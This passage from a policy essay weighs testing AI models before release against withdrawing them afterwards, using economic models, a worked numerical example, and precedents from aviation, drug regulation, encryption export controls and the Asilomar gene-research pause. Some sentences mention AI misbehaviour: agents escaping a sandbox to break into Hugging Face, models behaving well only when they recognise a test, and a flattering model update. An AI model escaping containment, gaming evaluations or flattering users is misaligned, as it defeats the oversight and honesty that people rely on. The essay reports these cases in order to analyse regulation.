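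| An accident during tests inside the company | No, if the order covers only public access | Rules for internal use: isolation, constant monitoring and a duty to pause after a serious alert |

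## Should a model that can be withdrawn be released sooner?

A government has less reason to delay a model's release for weeks if it can have the model switched off within days of finding a problem. This is the best argument for releasing hosted models early, and economists have studied versions of it since the 1970s. Their work supports early release when harm builds up gradually and stops once the provider withdraws the model. The argument is weaker if a single misuse can do permanent damage, or if people depend on the model so heavily that nobody wants to switch it off.

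### Collingridge's dilemma and option value

In 1980 the sociologist David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. At first a government can easily change a technology's course, but it doesn't know enough about the harms to justify stepping in. By the time the harms are obvious, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). He therefore recommended decisions that are easy to correct later, even though keeping them correctable can be expensive.

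The decision to release a hosted model is easier to correct than most decisions of this kind, but officials still have to find out what the harms are. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that risks have been harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is a broad, loosely defined set of abilities. Both conditions apply to frontier models.

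*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines the value of keeping a choice open when deciding whether to develop a wilderness before anyone knows how valuable it would be if left alone. Suppose a country would gain 10 from building a dam if the valley turned out to be ordinary and lose 8 if it turned out to be precious, and both outcomes are equally likely. Building now is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a survey is worth 5, minus any loss from the delay, because the country then builds only if the valley is ordinary. Economists call the extra 4 "quasi-option value". According to the OECD, it arises only when a decision involves uncertainty, an irreversible step and a chance to learn more.

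The country would have no such reason to wait if it could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost. Releasing a hosted model is a little like building a removable dam, while publishing a model's weights is like building a permanent one.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the country could learn the valley's value only by building there, it would learn nothing by waiting. Economists who study AI disagree about much the same point.

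### Learning by waiting or by using

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for going slowly. They imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some industries that adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Society learns about the danger only over time. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, no matter how many industries have switched.

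In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the industries using the technology cannot then stop using it. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the 20% to about 8%. The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up later. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. Adoption is slower when progress is faster because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. When the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption.

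Acemoglu and Lensman are cautious because some industries may be unable to return to the old technology. Their rule for when an industry should switch multiplies the expected loss from a disaster by the chance that the industry can't switch back. If that chance were zero, the industry should adopt the new technology as soon as it was more productive than the old one. A hosted model that customers could drop overnight would be close to this case. But their example of an irreversible use is chatbots in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. A provider can switch off a chatbot, but that doesn't restore the way schools taught before.

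*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people discover harms by using the technology, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose an AI system brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 3 in each. If a government could learn nothing about the harm while the system was in use, it should adopt the system only if the chance of harm is below one in three.

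Suppose that full use in the first period reveals whether the system is harmful, and that the government can then remove it. With a 40% chance of harm, the first period brings an average loss of 0.2. The second brings an average gain of 0.6, because there is a 60% chance that the system proves safe and stays. Adopting it is now worthwhile, as it would be with any chance of harm below 50%.

If the government can't withdraw the system, Gans's advice depends on what the government would have done without a chance to learn. An optimistic government that would have adopted the system everywhere should hold back somewhat, while a pessimistic one that would have rejected it may want a limited trial. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm without public use, there is no reason to hurry.

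*Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) reaches a similar result for company mergers and other activities whose effects regulators learn only afterwards. A regulator should block such an activity in advance only if it expects more harm than good and undoing the activity later would be expensive. Even an activity that looks slightly harmful may be worth trying if it is cheap enough to undo.

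Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that Gans considers hard to assess without real use. GPT-4o's flattery was similar, since OpenAI's tests missed it. But British and American testers could measure Kimi K3's hacking abilities on a simulated network, and nobody should want to learn about those abilities from real victims. The case for early release is therefore stronger for harms that tests miss and people can recover from.

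### Liability or approval

A government could also let companies choose when to release a model and make them pay for any harm. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm even if it was careful. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) summarises a 1992 result by the economist Steven Shavell that strict liability gives a firm good reason to investigate dangers, provided it can get a conclusive answer at a fixed cost.

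*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares liability with approval before release. Liability works well if developers know much more about the risks than regulators do, the two broadly agree about those risks, and courts can make developers pay. Approval works better if the damage could exceed what a developer can pay, or if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model. AI companies know their own models better than regulators do, which favours liability, but the victims of a large cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used.

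Guerreiro and colleagues worry most about overly optimistic developers. A developer that expects its model to do no harm also expects to pay no damages, so even full liability won't slow it down. A tax on expected harm is hard to set correctly because the regulator would need to know what the developer really believes, and the developer could pay less by pretending to be more worried than it is.

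Guerreiro and colleagues propose a solution with two stages. If the uncertainty about harm is small, the regulator allows full release at once. If it is large, the regulator lets a limited number of people use the model, then decides from the results whether to approve it for everyone or order its withdrawal. They cite Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, as an example of such a trial, although Anthropic restricted that release voluntarily. The trial is useful because the regulator can still reverse the release. If it couldn't, they would have the regulator allow or forbid the model at the start.

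This is the most practical of the three proposals for AI, since it uses real-world evidence without exposing everyone to the risk. However, Guerreiro and colleagues judge outcomes by the regulator's beliefs about the danger. If the regulator overestimates the danger, the same system will keep useful models from the public. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the ideal.

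### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when testing is worth the delay. It counts only the benefit and harm that a new model adds to what people could already do with other models.

Suppose the model is worth B a week to its users but has a probability p of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it does harm H a week until the provider withdraws it after T weeks, and it may also cause a permanent loss L. The government could require tests before release, which take D weeks and catch a share s of dangerous models.

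If the model is safe, testing costs users D weeks of benefit. If the model is dangerous and the tests catch it, society avoids the harm but gives up the benefit the model would have brought before its withdrawal. If the tests miss a dangerous model, it comes out later and does the same damage, so testing makes no difference. Testing first is therefore better when

p × s × (H × T + L − B × T) > (1 − p) × B × D

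Suppose a week's benefit is 1 and the tests take four weeks, close to the 30 days in the June 2026 executive order. Suppose also that 2% of models are dangerous and the tests catch 80% of those. The right-hand side is then 3.92 and p × s on the left is 0.016, so the amount in the first brackets must exceed 245 for testing to be the better choice.

Suppose a dangerous model does harm of 100 a week and no permanent damage. If the provider withdraws it after one week, the amount in brackets is 99, and immediate release is better. If withdrawal takes three weeks, the amount is 297, and testing is better. The better choice changes at about two and a half weeks, so a government that wants early release has to be confident that someone will notice the danger and act on it within that time.

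Permanent damage can make testing before release the better choice even when withdrawal is quick. If the provider takes one week to withdraw the model but the model also causes a permanent loss of 200, the amount in brackets is 299, and testing is better. If the permanent loss is above 245 and happens before the withdrawal, testing is better however quickly the provider acts. A leaked method for making a biological weapon could be a harm of this kind.

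Faster tests also matter. If they took one week and were just as good, the amount in brackets would have to exceed only about 61, so testing first would be the better choice even in the case where withdrawal takes one week and nothing permanent happens.

### When a power to suspend is worth having

Suppose a company would take three weeks to withdraw a dangerous model on its own, while a government with the power to suspend it could take it offline in one. In the example, a dangerous model does 99 units more harm than good each week, so suspending it two weeks sooner prevents 198 units of net harm. Since 2% of models in the example are dangerous, the power to suspend is worth an average of 3.96 units per model.

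Officials will sometimes suspend a safe model. If a wrongful suspension lasted three weeks and users lost another two weeks' benefit switching to a different model, the power to suspend models would still be worth having even if officials wrongly suspended up to about 81% of safe models. That limit depends on how harmful the dangerous models are. If they did harm of 10 a week instead of 100, the limit would fall to about 7%.

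The table is again based on harm of 100 a week, and on the assumption that officials wrongly suspend 10% of safe models. It shows the average loss per model, in weeks of benefit, compared with the ideal of releasing every safe model immediately and no dangerous ones.

| | Release at once | Test for four weeks first |
|---|---|---|
| No permanent loss, no power to suspend | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| No permanent loss, power to suspend | 2.5 | 4.8 |
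| Permanent loss of 200, no power to suspend | 9.9 | 5.9 |
| Permanent loss of 200, power to suspend | 6.5 | 5.6 |

Releasing the model at once and keeping the power to suspend it is best when no harm is permanent. If some harm is permanent, it is best to test the model before release and also keep that power, though the power adds little because tests that catch 80% of dangerous models leave fewer for a suspension to stop. After such tests, the power is worth having only if officials wrongly suspend fewer than about 16% of safe models.

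The table leaves out how the power to withdraw a model affects companies' willingness to launch one. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that the power to reverse a decision can stop a firm from starting a useful project, because the firm may have to pay to undo it. If a safe model would serve its users for 50 weeks, the power to withdraw models would lose all its value once it deterred about one launch in twelve, even if officials never suspended a safe model. In some cases a regulator does better by promising not to reopen a decision, or by compensating the firm if it does.

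Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that the threat of reversal can also make a firm behave better than profit alone would require, because the firm wants to persuade the regulator to leave its product on the market. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare a withdrawal power with liability that would make the firm pull its product at the same point. If testing is cheap, the firm tests for longer and launches later under the withdrawal power, because a product with stronger evidence at launch is likely to stay on sale for longer. A power to suspend could therefore delay some releases even without a licensing rule.

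Officials should need less proof to suspend a model when the potential harm is greater. Figueroa and colleagues find that a regulator should have the power to ban a product without proof of harm when the expected harm is very large, but not when it is moderate. They reason that many regulators care more about consumers than about firms' profits, and so ban too readily. They also find that when rules lead the regulator to the right decisions, firms may gain nothing by investigating harm themselves. Their analysis concerns products that are hard to change after launch. It fits a hosted model less well, because the provider may be able to add a filter instead of withdrawing the model.

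### What the example leaves out

Nobody knows p, and the answer is very sensitive to it. If 1% of models are dangerous, the amount in brackets must exceed 495 for testing to be the better choice, but if 5% are, it need only exceed 95. A company and a regulator could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they disagreed only about p. The quality of the tests is uncertain too. If models behave well only because they recognise a test, and the tests catch 40% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the original threshold doubles to 490.

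A government can respond to this uncertainty by releasing a model in steps. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study rules for a regulator that doesn't know how a developer will learn about a technology's risks. According to Guerreiro and colleagues' summary, a limit on use that changes over time performs well even without that knowledge. For a hosted model, this could mean starting with a few thousand users and raising the limit as evidence comes in, so that a wrong guess about p does less damage.

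Competition gives a company a stronger reason to skip tests than the example suggests, because waiting four weeks may lose it customers for good. Testing also prevents less harm if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model during those weeks. Figueroa and colleagues find that a firm competing for a whole market puts less effort into investigating harm than a monopolist would, but that total effort can still be higher because several firms are investigating. This is more likely when luck plays a large part in who wins, since time spent on safety then reduces a firm's chance of winning by less.

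Withdrawing a model does more harm as people come to depend on it, but the example assumes that withdrawal is equally easy in the first week and the fiftieth. Suppose officials discover that a model does 2 units more harm than good each week and would stay in use for another 50 weeks. Leaving it online would do 100 units of net harm. If businesses have built so much on the model that losing it would do 120 units of harm, officials should leave it online, even though they would have been right to block it at the start.

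Companies can increase that dependence on purpose. Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that a firm facing possible reversal has a reason to make reversal costlier than it should be. They point to Facebook's integration of its platform with WhatsApp's, which would make a break-up more expensive. An AI company could do something similar by tying its model closely to customers' files and software. Most of this integration would also be useful to customers, so a regulator would find it hard to tell whether the company was improving its service or protecting itself. A review in the first weeks after release, while customers can still leave easily, would avoid some of the problem.

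Officials may also hesitate to withdraw a popular service even when the evidence is good, because users would feel the loss at once and might never notice the harm that withdrawal prevented. A small chance of hesitation is enough to change the result. Suppose withdrawal takes one week in nine cases out of ten, but 20 weeks in the tenth because officials fear the public's reaction. The average is then 2.9 weeks, the amount in brackets rises from 99 to about 287, and testing first becomes the better choice. The June 2026 order is weak evidence of how likely such a delay is, because few customers can have depended on Fable 5 by then.

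## What do aircraft, medicines, encryption and gene research show about control and innovation?

Older technologies provide figures for how quickly officials act against dangerous products and how much useful work is lost to testing them first. After fatal crashes, the US government has taken between four days and four and a half months to ground a type of aircraft, and it has taken years to withdraw medicines. In the 1990s it tried to stop encryption software from leaving the country, which was much harder because anyone could copy the software. Gene researchers paused some of their own experiments in 1974, before anyone was known to have been harmed.

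### How regulators approve and ground aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls American aircraft at several points. To get a type certificate for a new design, the maker must show that it meets detailed standards. In the 1970s, a maker could satisfy the rule on metal fatigue by showing that the plane would survive gusts of stated strengths even after one main structural part had failed. Each finished plane then needs its own airworthiness certificate. If a fault appears later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which orders airlines to inspect or repair their planes by a deadline. In an emergency, it can ground the planes.

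On May 25, 1979, an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 during take-off from Chicago, and the crash killed 273 people. Within three days the FAA ordered inspections of the pylons, the structures that hold the engines to the wings. Investigators suspected a maintenance shortcut in which mechanics used a forklift to handle the engine and pylon as one piece, although the job allowed an error of only a sixteenth of an inch. The FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, grounded only the planes that had been serviced this way.

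An association of airline passengers sued to have every DC-10 grounded. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, one judge deferred to the FAA, but another, Aubrey Robinson, granted the request. On June 5 inspectors found cracks that seemed unrelated to the forklift, and the next day Bond suspended the type certificate. The suspension grounded 138 planes at eight US airlines, according to The Air Current, and all but one of the foreign airlines followed voluntarily. The maker, McDonnell Douglas, called the order "an extreme and unwarranted act".

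Bond needed only reason to believe that the DC-10 might not meet the certification rules, not proof that it was unsafe, and his order named the rule on metal fatigue. The suspension would last until the FAA found that the plane met the standards, so everyone knew roughly what the maker had to show. Anthropic had no such standard to meet in June 2026. Commerce acted ten days after the president's June 2 executive order, which, as Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* points out, had given officials 60 days to decide which cyber abilities should subject a model to special treatment.

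The DC-10 stayed on the ground for 37 days. *FAA History Lesson* (2008) recounts that the FAA's investigators eventually traced both the crash and the other cracks to the forklift procedure, and that American and Continental paid penalties of $500,000 and $100,000 for using it. Bond's earlier, narrower grounding had therefore covered the right planes, though he could not have known that on June 6. *Time* put the airlines' losses at about $5 million a day, which would come to $185 million over the 37 days. The longer grounding still had some use. When the planes returned, the FAA banned the one-piece procedure, required repeated pylon inspections, and ordered changes to the system that warns pilots of a stall.

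Airlines could also challenge the suspension while it lasted. *Blow to DC10 hopes*, a New Zealand newspaper report from that July, describes a ruling by Judge William Fowler that would have lifted the order within 48 hours unless the FAA appealed. The FAA said it would appeal and that a separate order would keep the planes grounded in any case.

### The 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 as the latest version of a plane it had first approved half a century earlier. The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle at which the plane met the air. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died.

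The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes the FAA's response to the crash. Eight days afterward, the agency reminded pilots how to deal with the symptoms. In December it estimated that there would be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not repair MCAS. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, expected by July 2019. There may have seemed to be enough time, since the predicted crashes were spread over decades. But Boeing delivered nearly 150 more planes over the next few months, and on March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

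By March 12, China, Australia, Britain, France and Germany had grounded the MAX, but that evening the FAA said it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next morning Boeing showed officials that the two crashed planes had moved in similar ways, and that a part found at the crash site was in the position that allows MCAS to switch on. The FAA grounded the plane that afternoon, three days after the second crash and 135 days after the first.

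The grounding lasted 20 months, according to Al Jazeera's *US transport department faults aviation body over Boeing 737 MAX*. By January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. Engineers also found faults unrelated to MCAS, including bundles of wires that ran too close together. Some of the time went on problems that certification had missed, so the length of the grounding is poor evidence that regulators were overcautious.

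In the most recent case, a UPS cargo plane, an MD-11, lost an engine and crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, on November 4, 2025. Boeing, which had inherited the design, recommended grounding the MD-11 before the FAA made the grounding compulsory, according to Broderick's *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*. The FAA's order came within four days of the crash. AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10* reports that the FAA soon extended the order to the remaining DC-10s because their pylons were similar. The FAA cleared the MD-11 to fly again in May 2026 after approving Boeing's plan for its return, V7N reported.

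Boeing's knowledge of the plane probably helped speed up the grounding. But UPS blames Boeing's earlier advice for its decision not to inspect the planes more thoroughly before the crash (Betz, 2026, *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*). A regulator that waits for the maker's advice may therefore act quickly in some cases and far too late in others.

### Letting the maker do the checking

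Boeing employees did many of the FAA's checks on the 737 MAX. The FAA has delegated work to aircraft makers for decades, partly because it could never employ enough engineers to do everything itself. In 2005, the FAA gave the companies more authority over how they did that work.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the MAX. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and nothing ensured that the Boeing staff working on the FAA's behalf were independent enough. The House Transportation Committee found that some of these staff had raised important problems inside Boeing without properly informing the FAA. In an FAA survey, 56% of employees in the aircraft certification service said that the agency was under too much outside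 influence and that this was affecting safety.

The FAA took over Boeing's final checks on every new MAX in 2019, and on the larger 787 in 2022. *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (Funk, 2026) describes how the agency tested whether Boeing could resume them. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors did the checks in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA decided to return the checks to Boeing.

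AI companies also do most of their own safety testing, and a government could use this method by repeating a sample of their tests. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also concerned whether workers had built each plane correctly, but the fault in MCAS was in the design, so even a correctly built MAX had it.

The MAX also shows that an update to an approved product can introduce a new danger. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not deal properly with new technology in existing aircraft models. AI companies change their models far more often than Boeing changes its planes. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was an update to a model already in wide use, so a licence that covered only new models would not have applied to it.

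Several current AI proposals borrow from aviation, but plane crashes are easier to detect and investigate than AI misuse. A crash is obvious, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders, whereas a cyberattack may leave no trace of the model used to carry it out. However, an AI company can fix every copy of a hosted model at once, while an airline has to inspect its planes one by one.

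### The 1962 drug law

From 1938, American drug companies had to show that a new medicine was safe before they could sell it. The rule had its most famous success with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence, and the drug never reached the US market. Some doctors did give it to patients as an experimental drug, under the very loose rules of the time.

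The scandal helped push a stricter law through Congress in 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA gained control over how they ran human trials. The law also ended a rule that let a company sell a drug if the FDA had not rejected it within 180 days.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how much the new law reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a statistical model based on the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors, and how many drugs companies had already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed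 the whole fall to the law.

Losing those drugs matters only if they would have been useful. Peltzman reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of new drugs should have fallen as doctors learned the truth. On the whole they did not. Hospitals, where expert committees often chose the drugs, were slower to buy new ones but apparently came to share other buyers' view of them. Drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories after one year, compared with 14.0% elsewhere. After four years, they had 11.8% in hospitals and 13.6% elsewhere.

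Peltzman estimated the lost benefit to patients at $300 million to $400 million a year, well above what they saved by not buying useless drugs. The net cost was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on Americans' prescription spending.

There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributed that fall to changes in the market, but his model used only 15 years of data. He also found that the American Medical Association questioned the effectiveness or value of 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962, and only 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. That looks like a real improvement, although a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The calculation also left out safety, which Peltzman studied separately.

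*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a direct reply to Peltzman, makes a more basic objection. Patients and doctors can't judge many drugs from experience, and without a referee, companies that run cheap, poor trials will outcompete those that run careful ones. The FDA acts as the referee by deciding in advance how good a trial must be. According to the paper, the FDA can also make research more expensive by setting the standard too high. Waxman, a Democratic congressman who wrote several laws on food and drugs, argued that acting against misleading claims after a product is on sale cannot protect consumers. The opposite view is still popular among free-market economists. Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who call the 1962 law a second and worse thalidomide tragedy because they argue it has caused deaths for six decades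 by discouraging new drugs.

### How long drugs were delayed

According to a study Peltzman used, new drugs before 1962 took about two years on average to go from clinical testing to approval. By the early 1970s, the industry chemist Lewis Sarett estimated that developing a drug took eight to ten years and cost more than $10 million. The 1962 law did not necessarily add six years or more, because the two figures probably cover different stages. Scientific standards were also rising, and companies might have run longer trials without the law.

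A comparison with Britain helps separate these causes, since British firms worked with similar science under different rules. The United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many as Britain from 1966 to 1971. The comparison may understate the law's effect, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to satisfy the FDA, and some may have abandoned drugs they would otherwise have sold at home.

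These estimates don't predict the effect of regulating AI, because Peltzman studied a law that mainly added a requirement to prove that drugs work. AI companies would mostly have to prove that their models are safe, and a programmer can often tell within minutes whether code written by a model runs. But a delay of the same length would harm an AI company far more than a drug company. A patent protects a drug for years, while a model that spent two years in review would be out of date before anyone could use it.

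Delay can also lead people to use substitutes. Patients who can't get an approved drug may turn to unproven treatments that the FDA does not control. Similarly, a programmer waiting for a hosted model may download an open-weight one.

### Vioxx and Makena

Medicines also show how slowly a company or regulator may use a power to withdraw a product. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. The next year, a trial of about 8,000 patients found several times as many heart attacks among those taking Vioxx as among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck said that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, which was possible because the trial had no placebo group. The FDA approved new label wording about heart risks in 2002, and Vioxx stayed on sale. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 because a placebo-controlled trial had found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among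 patients on Vioxx. David Graham, an FDA safety scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

Merck could have stopped selling Vioxx at any time during those four years, but it had an explanation for the early results that nobody had disproved, and the drug earned about $2.5 billion a year. An AI company could be in the same position. It can see every request to a hosted model but not what happens to users afterwards. If a chatbot gradually made some people more depressed, the company might need a long study to find out, and would have little commercial reason to hurry.

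Under a different arrangement, called accelerated approval, the FDA approves a drug early if the company shows an effect that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, on these terms in 2011. Fortune (2023) describes the early evidence as a small study.

The second trial did not confirm Makena's benefit. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, held in October 2022. The FDA withdrew its approval of Makena and eight generic versions on April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023). That was two and a half years after the proposal (Craven, 2023, *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*) and about 12 years after the original approval.

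According to Fortune, Makena was the first drug approved on early data that the FDA formally forced off the market, because other makers had given in once the agency made its intentions clear. Even Makena's owner, Covis, announced a voluntary withdrawal in March 2023 (Contemporary Pediatrics), a month before the FDA's decision. The formal procedure matters most when a company refuses, and here it was very slow. The delay did less harm than it would have with a more dangerous drug, although Makena's possible side effects included blood clots and depression.

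Congress responded in December 2022 by letting the FDA require companies to start the second trial before approval, and by speeding up the withdrawal procedure. With a hosted model, a regulator could go further and make the model's permission expire on a set date unless the company had produced the evidence, which would give the company a reason to finish its study on time. Enforcement would also be easier than with a drug, because a hosted model leaves no stock behind. When the FDA withdrew Makena, it acknowledged that some of the drug was already in the supply chain.

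### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, US law classed most strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a State Department licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to remain able to read foreign messages. It readily allowed exports of ordinary software only if the keys were short, usually no more than 40 bits.

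A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a group of computers to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the work. Netscape made one version of its web browser with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using his institute's spare computing power. Less than two years later, Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit message in about three and a half hours.

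The controls could not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. Because the rules did not cover printed books, PGP's supporters later published its source code as books, took them to Europe and scanned them into a computer.

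Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that he needed a licence, and in 1995 he challenged the rules in court. A federal judge ruled that source code was a form of speech, and in May 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadline and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

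That decision never became a lasting precedent, because the appeal court cancelled it by agreeing to rehear the case with more judges, and the government then changed the rules before the new hearing. The reasoning would also only partly help an AI company, since it concerned source code, which programmers write partly for other people to read. Nobody can read a model's weights in that way, and customers of a hosted model receive neither its code nor its weights. The panel's complaints about discretion and deadlines are more relevant, since Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had no end date and the rules gave him wide discretion.

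### Why the government gave way

The Clinton administration moved export controls on most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, and in January 2000 it removed most of the remaining limits. Companies could then export consumer products with keys of any length after a technical review, and programmers could post their source code online if they notified the government. The Bernstein case was one reason for the change, but online shops and banks also needed strong encryption, and more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill to relax the controls. Foreign companies were selling the same technology, and researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999.

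Estimates of lost sales varied widely. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the controls would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion over five years. Two years earlier, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had put the plausible minimum at a few hundred million dollars a year. The larger figures depended on guesses about how fast the market would grow and how many customers would choose a foreign product because of its encryption. Nobody could check the 1998 forecast because the government relaxed the controls within two years.

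The damage to security is easier to demonstrate. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak export keys, which software makers had left in their products for compatibility. The attack worked on Americans as well as foreigners, 15 years after the rules requiring those keys had ended.

The controls probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in everyday products, and intelligence agencies may have gained a lot from the extra years, though the evidence for that is mostly secret. The controls failed in the end because people abroad could copy the software or write their own. The same problem applies to open-weight models but not to hosted ones.

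### The pause in gene research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

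In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and on those that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. Most genetics research could continue. No law backed the request, but scientists seem to have followed it almost everywhere.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume gene research. They agreed that precautions should increase with the estimated risk, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms. They also proposed using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. They considered a few experiments too dangerous to do with the methods of the time.

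The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They were binding only on NIH-funded research, but few university biologists could afford to lose that money. Local governments could add their own restrictions. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months.

The guidelines slowed some useful work. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. The start-up Genentech and its partners avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and they were the first to produce human insulin in bacteria. The FDA approved that insulin for patients in 1982. The restrictions changed which team succeeded first, but they did not stop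 the industry from growing.

Meanwhile the danger came to look much smaller. Tests showed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* had trouble surviving in the human gut. NIH scientists also gave mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus, and found that the mice were far less likely to be infected this way than by the virus itself. The NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times afterwards, until most experiments needed few special precautions.

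Some scientists, including James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, came to think the alarm had been a mistake. Berg defended the pause, arguing that it had won the public's trust. Both may be partly right. The pause probably prevented no disaster, but nobody knew that in 1974, and its most restrictive part lasted only about seven months. The guidelines burdened research for longer, though less than a permanent law might have. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s and passed none of them, which left the NIH free to change its rules as evidence came in.

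The organisers had some advantages that AI regulators lack. In 1974, relatively few laboratories could do the work, one agency paid for much of it, and hardly anyone was making money from it yet. AI companies compete for billions of dollars and depend on investors who want results. A voluntary pause would cost each company more, and each would have more reason to suspect that a rival was secretly continuing.

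Asilomar is more useful as a guide to tests inside AI companies. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a sandbox that was supposed to contain them, much as a dangerous microbe might escape from a laboratory. Gene researchers matched containment to the risk of each experiment, added a second barrier in case the first failed, and later checked whether the precautions were necessary. An AI company could do the same, with stricter isolation for models that can find unknown flaws in software and lighter rules for weaker ones.

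### The four technologies compared

| | Speed of recall | Can tests find the danger first? | Number of makers | Ease of copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
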